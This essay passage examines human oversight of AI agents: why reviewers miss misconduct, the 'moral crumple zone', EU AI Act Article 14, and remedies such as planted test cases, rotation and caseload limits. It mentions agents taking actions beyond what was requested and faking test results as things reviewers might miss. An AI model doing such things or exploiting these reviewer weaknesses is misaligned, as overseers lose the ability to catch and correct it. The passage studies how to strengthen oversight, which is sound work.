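An organisation that looks only at decisions can easily mistake inattention for tolerance. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of bad acts and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable ones, which gives her a threshold of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. She then starts approving 30% of her cases unread, but judges the others as before. She now catches 59% of bad acts overall and wrongly flags 11% of acceptable ones. The usual formulas would put her threshold at 1.2 and her sensitivity at 1.4, so she would seem more tolerant and less discerning, although she judges the cases she reads just as she did before. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe the same difficulty in experiments on watchkeeping, where people who stop paying attention for a while produce neither hits nor false alarms.

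Flagrant test cases can help distinguish a reviewer who has become more tolerant from one who skips cases. Suppose flagrant acts average 4 on the scale of how wrong they look, and ordinary bad acts average 2. A more tolerant reviewer, with a threshold of 1.5, will still catch 99% of the flagrant acts. A reviewer who skips 30% of her cases will catch at most 70% of them, however flagrant they are.

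Reduced responsibility is harder to detect, because a reviewer may recognise and condemn a wrong but not act on it because she no longer feels that stopping it is her job. That would be moral disengagement. To detect this, an organisation could ask her to judge some acts without deciding what to do about them, and tell her in a random share of cases that nobody else will check. The table shows what the organisation might expect to find.

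| What has changed | Flagrant test cases | Borderline acts she is asked to judge | Cases that nobody else will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her moral standard | Catches nearly all | Calls more of them acceptable | Flags about as many as usual |
| Her attention | Misses many | Judges them as before | May read more carefully |
| Her sense of responsibility | May leave some to others | Judges them as before | Flags more than usual |

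These predictions have not yet been tested, and the causes can overlap. A person who no longer feels answerable has less reason to read carefully, and one who has come to see minor deceptions as normal may stop looking for them.

### The person who takes the blame

People who feel little responsibility for a system may still get most of the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. In the experiments on delegation, by contrast, principals tried to shift blame onto a machine.

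A 2018 accident in Arizona shows part of this pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about its operators' automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road, but her job was to stay alert in a car that seldom required her to intervene.

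Approval requests can put an office worker in a similar position. If she clicks "allow" hundreds of times a day, the log will show that she authorised everything the agent did, including scripts whose contents she never saw.

European Union law makes companies partly responsible for human oversight of AI. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override their output and stop them. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

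The law therefore requires more than an overseer's presence, but it doesn't specify how many cases an overseer can review properly in a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet their requirements. Awareness alone may also achieve little. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive did not affect their performance.

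### Which remedies work

The best evidence is for planted test cases. Many countries require airports to use software that projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted one, and in the United States those who do badly over a month have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and real Ts appeared in only a tenth of the displays. When 50 displays with feedback were added, students missed fewer real Ts without raising more false alarms, whether half or all of the added displays contained a T.

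When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter helped them find that letter much more than the other. Becker and colleagues think planted targets work because people come to expect that kind of target. A company that plants only stolen passwords in its agents' records may therefore help reviewers spot stolen passwords but not faked test results.

Older results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen each image. However, adding a second screener is expensive, and studies disagree about whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect.

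The evidence for rotating reviewers is only indirect. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. Moving reviewers to other work might do the same, but no trial seems to have tested this with people who supervise AI agents. Rotation also doesn't make misconduct more common, so a rested reviewer may still miss it because it is rare.

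Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the advice. They still followed some of the wrong advice, and they liked these versions of the system less. A company could easily hide an automatic monitor's verdict until the reviewer has given her own. Getting an independent view is harder when an agent asks to run a command, because the request already shows the agent's choice.

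Holding a named person accountable can also reduce automation bias, provided she is accountable for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment, again by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who were accountable for accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. In Marcoccia and colleagues' own studies, small payments for accuracy had a similar but limited effect. Rewards may also help direct attention. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets paid the same.

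However, a person named on a form can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she could not prevent, if she has no time to read the records or no power to stop the agent. Naming her also works badly if her bonus depends on how much work she approves. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose removing approval targets and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from the output. They base these proposals on research in other settings and did not test them on people supervising agents.

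Asking people fewer questions doesn't always make them more careful, so smaller caseloads may not prevent the decline seen among Anthropic's testers. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model cleared eight harmless actions, leaving people with ten decisions instead of 18. They still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 40% among those who decided on everything. In another version, people wrote rules in advance for what the assistant could do. They mostly chose "ask me", received about 11 requests on average, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. But participants spent only about 11 minutes on the study, so fatigue had little time to build up, and lighter caseloads might matter more over a full working day.

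Time per case may be more important than the number of requests. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. If a proper review takes about 11 minutes, one person can do about 40 in a working day. A company whose agents finish 400 tasks a day would need about ten reviewers, or would have to choose which tasks to leave unchecked.
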